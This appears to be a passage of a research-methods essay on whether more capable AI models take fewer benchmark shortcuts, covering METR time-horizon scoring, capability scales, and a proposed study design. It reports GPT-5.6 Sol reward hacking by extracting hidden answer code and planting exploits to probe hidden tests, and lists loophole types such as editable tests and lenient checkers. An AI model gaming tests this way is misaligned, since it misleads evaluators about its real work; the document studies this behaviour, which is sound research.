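Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and h is the model's time horizon, the value of t at which its chance of success is 50%.

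To estimate h, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, which left little to set an upper bound on the estimate. The model's horizon was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR (2026) reports that this version of the collection already had 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. METR had also changed or removed some tasks, including ones that were easy to reward-hack.

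A bigger problem for this purpose appeared in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had tested in the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

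| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. METR concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

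Each of the three treatments can bias the score. Suppose two equally capable models can each solve 60 of 100 tasks honestly. The first never cheats and scores 60%. The second cheats successfully on 20 tasks, 10 of which it could have solved honestly, so it solves 50 tasks honestly and fails 30. It scores 50% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if cheating counts as success, and 62.5% (50 out of 80) if the researcher discards the 20 tasks.

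The scoring rule can therefore create a relation between capability and cheating where none exists. Counting cheating as failure makes models that cheat look less capable, so a plot of cheating against capability across many models would slope downwards and seem to support the claim that capability reduces cheating. Counting it as success would produce the opposite slope. A researcher who uses time horizons should plot the results under all three rules, and shouldn't trust a slope that changes direction between them.

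MMLU largely avoids this problem, because cheating on a coding task doesn't affect an exam score. That is the best reason to keep it as a second measure. The ECI is partly exposed to it, because it includes coding benchmarks as well as exams. Ho and colleagues' code is public, so a researcher could recalculate the index without any benchmarks where agents can tamper with the scoring.

METR's November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its collection, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Longer tasks should help to separate the strongest models, but evaluators still have to decide how to score cheating. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who wrote the update, *AI R&D-relevant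 model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, also warn in the rest of its title that measurement is becoming more difficult, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on one figure.

### Why one unit is not always the same amount

A rise from 20 to 25 degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming as a rise from 30 to 35. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals like these. Ten more points on an exam may require a small improvement or an enormous one, depending on the exam's questions.

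The ECI spaces models using an S-shaped curve, which is an assumption. Epoch AI describes the resulting scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Under this curve, on a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 95% to 98% counts as much as going from 50% to 72%. According to the essay, a straight line with cut-off ends fits the same data about equally well (an R² of 0.868, compared with 0.864 for the curve) but would space the models differently.

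Time horizons have a natural unit, but equal differences in time are not obviously equal differences in capability, and the data don't determine whether a linear or logarithmic scale is right. The essay gives time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to minutes, the gain between these two versions would be larger than all the progress before it. On a logarithmic scale, the gain is about 1.3 doublings.

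This objection weakens claims about the speed of AI progress more than it weakens a study of shortcuts. The broad order of the models stays the same when the scale changes, and a rank correlation uses only the order. The researcher can't claim that the benefit of capability is levelling off, because stretching one end of the axis would straighten the curve. She can convey the size of an effect by naming the models, for example by reporting that the exploit rate fell from 12% to 5% between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The vertical axis doesn't have the same problem, because an exploit rate is a share of runs.

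### Comparisons that hold more things fixed

Even with a better capability measure, models from different developers still differ in how they were trained. Comparing versions of one model before and after a training stage avoids many of these differences, since the versions share their earlier training. The studies that have done this mostly found more shortcuts after reasoning training. However, a training stage usually changes both what a model can do and what it is inclined to do.

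Researchers who can train models can separate the effect of capability from the effect of training with loopholes. They train two copies of a model on the same tasks, with the loopholes open for one copy and closed for the other, then test both on new tasks with open loopholes. If both copies have become equally good at the work but only the one trained with open loopholes cheats more than the original model, the added capability was not the cause. If the copy trained with closed loopholes cheats less than the original, that would be some evidence that capability reduces cheating. Outsiders can run this experiment only on open models, which may not behave like the leading closed ones.

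Varying reasoning effort takes much less compute because it requires no training, and the model stays the same. But extra time helps a model find loopholes as well as honest solutions. Zhao and colleagues saw something similar when they recorded SpecBench's gap after each step of the search for a better program. More steps did not reliably shrink the gap, and the worst-case gaps often grew. An effort experiment can show what a given model does with more time, which isn't the same as what a more capable model would do.

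In both designs, the tasks are still easier for a stronger model. To correct for this, the researcher can match the difficulty to the model. She prepares each task at several levels, closes the loopholes, and finds the level at which each model succeeds about half the time. She then reopens the loopholes and runs each model at its level, so every model has about the same need for a shortcut. The models no longer do identical tasks, however. A harder version might also offer more places to cheat, so the loophole has to stay the same at every level.

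She also needs to know whether each model could have used the loophole. One way to find out is to rerun the tasks with a prompt that asks the model to find a way to pass without doing the work, and explains that the aim is to test how secure the checks are. Dividing the ordinary exploit rate by the rate under this prompt roughly measures the model's willingness to use the loophole.

Suppose a small model cheats in 4% of ordinary runs and 20% of runs that invite it to, while a large one cheats in 12% and 80%. The large model cheats three times as often in ordinary runs, but its ratio of ordinary to invited cheating is 0.15, compared with 0.20 for the small model. It is far more able to cheat but slightly less willing. However, a model may refuse the invitation, which would make it look less able and therefore more willing, and the ratio is unstable when the invited rate is near zero. METR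 believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat, so the wording must be the same for every model.

Whatever the design, the results should report honest successes, exploits and failures separately. A single pass rate can't distinguish a model with 60 honest solutions in 100 runs from one with 40 honest solutions and 20 successful exploits. METR could calculate three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol only because it had labelled the cheating attempts. The results should also count failed attempts to cheat separately, since they show an inclination to cheat without the skill.

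### A plan for one study

The hypothesis is that a more capable model is less willing to use a loophole than a less capable one, when both are able to use it and honest work is equally hard for both.

**Models.** The study compares pairs of models, one larger and one smaller, that the same developer released at about the same time. It uses two generations from each of six developers, which makes 12 pairs, or 24 models. The two models in a pair should have similar training, although developers sometimes train the smaller model on the larger one's outputs, which could pass on the larger model's behavior. All the models run in the same agent software.

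The researcher only needs to know which model in each pair is more capable, so the size of a unit doesn't matter. She uses the ECI, recalculated without benchmarks that agents can tamper with, and runs MMLU on all 24 models with the same code. If the two measures rank a pair differently, she replaces that pair before she sees any results on shortcuts.

There are 40 programming tasks, each at five levels of difficulty. Ten have a readable file with the expected answers, ten have tests that the agent can edit, ten have visible tests that a lookup table would pass, and ten have a checker that accepts invented results. With four kinds of loophole, one model's peculiar habit is less likely to decide the outcome.

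| Stage | Loophole | Difficulty | Runs per model | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Closed | All five levels | 400 | Find the level with about 50% honest success |
| 2 | Open | Matched to the model | 400 | Measure the ordinary exploit rate |
| 3 | Open, with an invitation to use it | Matched to the model | 200 | Measure the ability to exploit |
| 4 | Open | Same level for all models | 200 | Reproduce the usual comparison |

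That is 1,200 runs per model and 28,800 in all. If a run cost $2 to $3, as most did in SpecBench, the total would be about $58,000 to $86,000. If the exploit rate were 10%, the 400 runs in stage 2 would give a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The actual error would be somewhat larger because runs of the same task resemble one another.

Scoring applies fixed rules to the logs to find exploits and runs hidden tests to check whether the finished programs work. Each run counts as an honest success, a successful exploit, a failed exploit or an honest failure. Two people check a random sample of runs from every category without knowing which model produced them.

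For each pair, the researcher divides each model's exploit rate in stage 2 by its rate in stage 3 and records which model has the lower ratio. She leaves out pairs in which either model exploits less than 10% of its stage 3 runs, because the ratio would be too uncertain. If all 12 pairs remain, the hypothesis gains support when the more capable model has the lower ratio in at least ten. A split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance about 4% of the time. She then repeats the count without each developer in turn, since two pairs from one company are not fully independent.

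The clearest evidence against the hypothesis would be a higher ratio for the more capable model in at least ten of the 12 pairs. A lower exploit rate for the more capable models in stage 4, without a lower ratio at matched difficulty, would also count against it. That would mean they cheat less on ordinary benchmarks because they get stuck less, and the advantage could disappear on harder work. A lower ratio for the more capable model in only six or seven pairs would fail to support the hypothesis without refuting it. Even if capability lowered willingness in three-quarters of all such pairs, a study of this size would find a lower ratio in ten or more pairs only about 39% of the time.

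### Checking a published plot

Someone who has only a finished plot of shortcuts against capability can ask these questions:

- Did the researchers run the capability test themselves, with the same settings for every model?
- Can cheating raise or lower the capability score, and does the slope survive a different scoring rule?
- Would an honest but less skilled model get a worse shortcut score?
- Were the weaker models able to use the loopholes?
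- Was honest work equally hard for all the models?
- How many models and developers are there, and does the slope remain when any one developer is left out?
- Does the conclusion depend only on the order of the models, or also on the distances between them?
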